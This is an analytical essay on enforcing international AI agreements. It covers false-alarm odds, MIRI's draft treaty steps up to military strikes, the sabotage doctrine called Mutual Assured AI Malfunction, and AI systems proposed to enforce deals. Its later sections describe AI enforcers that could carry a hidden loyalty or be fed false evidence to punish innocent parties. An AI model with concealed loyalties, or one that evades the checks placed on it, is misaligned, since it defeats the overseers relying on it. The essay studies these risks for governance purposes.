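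How they should respond to an alarm depends on the damage a mistaken response would cause. If the chance that the site is guilty is 7%, the odds are about 12.5 to one that it is innocent, so acting is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent at a guilty site is more than about 12.5 times the harm it would do at an innocent one. Pausing a computation for a week would easily meet that standard if the alternative might be a catastrophe. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons probably would not, because a war could be as disastrous as the project.

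If even a 1% chance justified force, as someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might argue, it would be justified to attack every flagged site, including the ten honest ones. Attacking honest sites would also weaken the reason to keep the pledge. If a party that keeps it still has a chance *f* of suffering the penalty, the deterrence threshold rises to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). If *G* equals *L* and *f* is 20%, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

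### From questions to sanctions

A graduated response lets the parties take small, reversible steps while the evidence is weak. MIRI's draft treaty sets out most of the steps in such a response, and other treaties have used some of them.

| Response | Terms in MIRI's draft | Harm if the alarm is false | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within five days | Very little | Yes, in arms control |
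| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the council's order, at most 20 a year in each country | Interrupted work, some risk to secrets | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it, but no state asked for one in the first 25 years |
| Suspension of work | The council may restrict AI activities or order a party to give up hardware | Lost work and income | Not for a pledge of this kind |
| Sanctions | The council may call for them | Economic damage and resentment | Yes, against Iran and North Korea |
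| Sabotage or armed force | Any party may act on credible evidence, as a last resort | Deaths and possibly war | Yes, against nuclear programmes |

The first step, waiting for the accused party to answer, can already take too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days, and Scher and colleagues halved this to five in their draft because AI moves quickly. Yet 5,000 diverted chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six days. A party with credible information may ask for a challenge inspection straight away, which would save time, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

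The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI agreement could copy that rule, but it would need a larger council.

Once the council had ordered an inspection, officials could watch the site for the 24 hours before entry and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host could wipe a disk in that time, but could hardly remove 1,250 eight-chip servers unseen. The limit of 20 inspections a year protects the host from harassment, but it also means inspectors need accurate alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied every month to 1,000 sites in one country, would produce about 120 false alarms a year.

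Suspending the suspected work would give the slower steps time to finish. MIRI's draft lets the council restrict a party's AI activities after finding a violation, but requiring a pause as soon as a challenge inspection begins would be safer. This recommendation is an inference from the timing test, and no AI agreement contains such a rule. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million, which the accusing party could repay if it was wrong. Inspectors could confirm the pause fairly easily, since it is simpler to tell whether chips are idle than what they are computing.

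Hardware could make a suspension almost immediate. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters, and locks that would stop chips from working unless several parties kept renewing the chips' licences. They list these as ways to discourage withdrawal but include neither in their draft. If a licence lasted a week, refusing to renew it would stop the chips within seven days. A licence lock is safer than a permanent switch because the parties could reverse a mistake, but a hostile government could use either to cripple an innocent rival.

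Sanctions are slower. The United Nations first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. Nine years later, in 2015, Iran accepted limits on the programme, which led to most of the sanctions being lifted. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sanctions might deter a controller from starting a project, but they are unlikely to stop one that takes only months.

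### Force in MIRI's draft

The draft's last resort is "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and end once the threat has gone. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

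Scher and colleagues include this explicitly because they think the threat of force is essential to the agreement, and that clear rules would make the threat more effective and harder to abuse. They point to Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. They also cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states will use sabotage and force to delay a weapons programme. But the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States struck a Chinese data centre, or China an American one.

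The draft's voting rules make this problem worse. Because council decisions need consensus, the United States and China could each block any finding of violation or sanctions against itself. But either could take Protective Actions without the council's permission if it thought it had credible evidence. The council would review the attack afterwards, and the attacker could veto a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft therefore has no compulsory step between asking questions and using force when the dispute is between the two strongest parties. A council with neutral members and no veto for the accused would close part of that gap, if either power would accept it.

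### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might use force even if they had signed no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position by default, because sabotage is relatively easy and no state could safely let a rival win.

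According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat alone might be enough to make countries restrain their own developers, to avoid provoking sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this would be better than a race, because both sides would slow down instead of speeding up.

MAIM still depends on verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it, though states could improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make MAIM more stable, though no pair of rivals has adopted them. These include distinguishing destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, using AI to help with inspections, and giving rivals joint off-switches.

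Critics doubt that states would see enough of a rival's progress to respond in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing this progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the lines a state must not cross are unclear and impossible to monitor, that sabotage may not prevent progress, and that huge stakes and uncertainty would make the threat unstable. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* is also sceptical.

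A large training run is harder to interpret than a nuclear explosion, which leaves no doubt that somebody has crossed a line, because the run might produce a superintelligence or just a better chatbot. Sabotage may also achieve less than it seems to, since bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or erase what the researchers had learned. As developers protect their systems better, milder options such as covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would leave only missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

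Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into insurmountable power. Even *Refining MAIM* accepts that states cannot be expected to remain passive. This is a good argument that a state might attack, but a weaker one that the attack would be justified or would work. A state acting alone on secret intelligence is especially prone to false alarms, since nobody else can check its evidence. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what could happen without a verified agreement than as a replacement for one. It also addresses only AI projects, so it would not stop a president from using existing AI to seize power in his own country.

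### Three conditions for lasting cooperation

Rivals might avoid such a confrontation by responding to small breaches early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives three conditions for cooperation to last this way. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough. A single breach must not be decisive. Both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation over a one-time gain from cheating.

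Verification can supply only the first of these. Whether a single breach could be decisive depends on technology, particularly on whether attack is easier than defence. The paper points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences so that both countries remained vulnerable to retaliation. AI powers might likewise keep the ability to disable each other's systems. A power would then need a much larger lead for cheating to be worthwhile. But the paper says this balance could be too fragile.

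A leader's patience affects whether he will keep a deal. Suppose keeping it is worth 1 unit a year, while cheating brings 5 units in the first year and nothing afterwards. If the leader values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping the deal is worth 1/(1 − *d*), so cheating is worth more if *d* is below 0.8. A leader who cares only about his time in office and has a 25% chance of losing it each year would have a *d* of at most 0.75, so he would cheat. If cheating brought permanent victory, even a very patient leader might do it.

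A record of honesty also becomes less reassuring as the stakes rise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that most parties would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later. A party that could eliminate the others would also have fewer future dealings to worry about. A commenter on the post replies that the parties could use their early dealings to make important outcomes depend on many small decisions instead of a few large ones. For a space pledge, this might mean releasing launch capacity in small yearly amounts, with inspections before each release.

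### AI systems that enforce the deal

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also considers using AI to make promises binding. Nobody has built any of the systems in this table for such an agreement.

| Proposed system | What it would do | What other parties would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliator | Punish a rival's breach even when its owner no longer benefits from doing so | It recognises real breaches, and its owner cannot switch it off or use it to attack |
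| Self-binding system | Damage its own owner if the owner breaks the deal | It would really act against its owner, who has no secret assets beyond its reach |
| Joint enforcer | Command an impartial military force strong enough to deter every party | It has no hidden loyalty, and no party can take control of it |

The automatic retaliator resembles "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack with very little human involvement. It would make a threat credible because retaliation would not depend on a leader keeping his nerve. An AI version could be less crude, answering a small breach with a small punishment. But other countries would have to know about it, since it could not deter them if it were secret, and they would have to believe its owner's description of when it would act.

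An automatic system would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. An automatic system would need equally good judgement about events its designers had not foreseen. If two rivals had such systems, one mistake could start a series of punishments, with each machine treating the other's response as a new breach.

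A self-binding system would use the same idea against its owner. A government might give an AI system control of equipment that could harm the government enough to make cheating unattractive, and let its rival inspect the system. The rival would then have to check that the equipment could really do that harm, that the system would notice a breach, and that nobody had a hidden way to disable it. The paper says the worry about observing the other side returns "just one layer removed". The rival would still have to search for undeclared chips and factories, because the system could not punish a breach it did not detect.

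A joint enforcer would be the most powerful of the three. The United States and China might build a military force controlled by AI systems that both had designed to uphold the deal. According to the paper, a world police force has never been feasible because anyone who captured it would win everything. The paper suggests that putting AI systems in control could solve this, since the motives of jointly designed systems might in principle be easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. Present methods are far from that, since auditors cannot yet rule out a hidden loyalty. A single mistake could give one person a force that no country could resist. Creating the enforcer would itself be an irreversible large-scale project, so the parties would need very strong evidence about it before they switched it on.

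Each proposal therefore moves the verification problem from the controller to the system that is supposed to restrain it. Inspectors would have to establish what goals the system had, who could change them, and whether its sensors were reliable. Anyone able to feed it false evidence could make it punish an innocent party.

The move could still make the problem smaller, because one system that both sides built for the purpose may be easier to examine than every laboratory, factory and ministry in a large country. The system would contain no trade secrets, and engineers from both sides could watch its training from the beginning. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes a similar argument for an arbitrator that several AI systems build together, since no participant could easily bias it in secret. It adds that such an arbitrator might need far more computing power than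 the systems it judged, which could cost more than the deal was worth. It also doubts that even a much more capable system could always read another's intentions. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still cannot fully explain its behaviour, although a commenter points out that the map omits the strengths of the connections, which an inspector of an AI model would have.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* leans toward the view that some mixture of these methods could hold a deal together, but warns that leaders may find them too strange or untested to accept. It also suggests some less exotic options. A deal might cover only the next twenty years and require new talks before it ended, although the parties might race for a stronger bargaining position as that date approached. The parties might also merge some of their functions, as members of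 the European Union did with trade policy, so that they depended on each other.

Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. They argue in Lawfare that a race is misguided because a winner with unassailable military power could annihilate the loser. In a shared laboratory, researchers from each side would see most of what the other side was doing there without waiting for an inspection. Either government could still run its own secret laboratory, and its scientists would bring home everything they had learned in the shared one.
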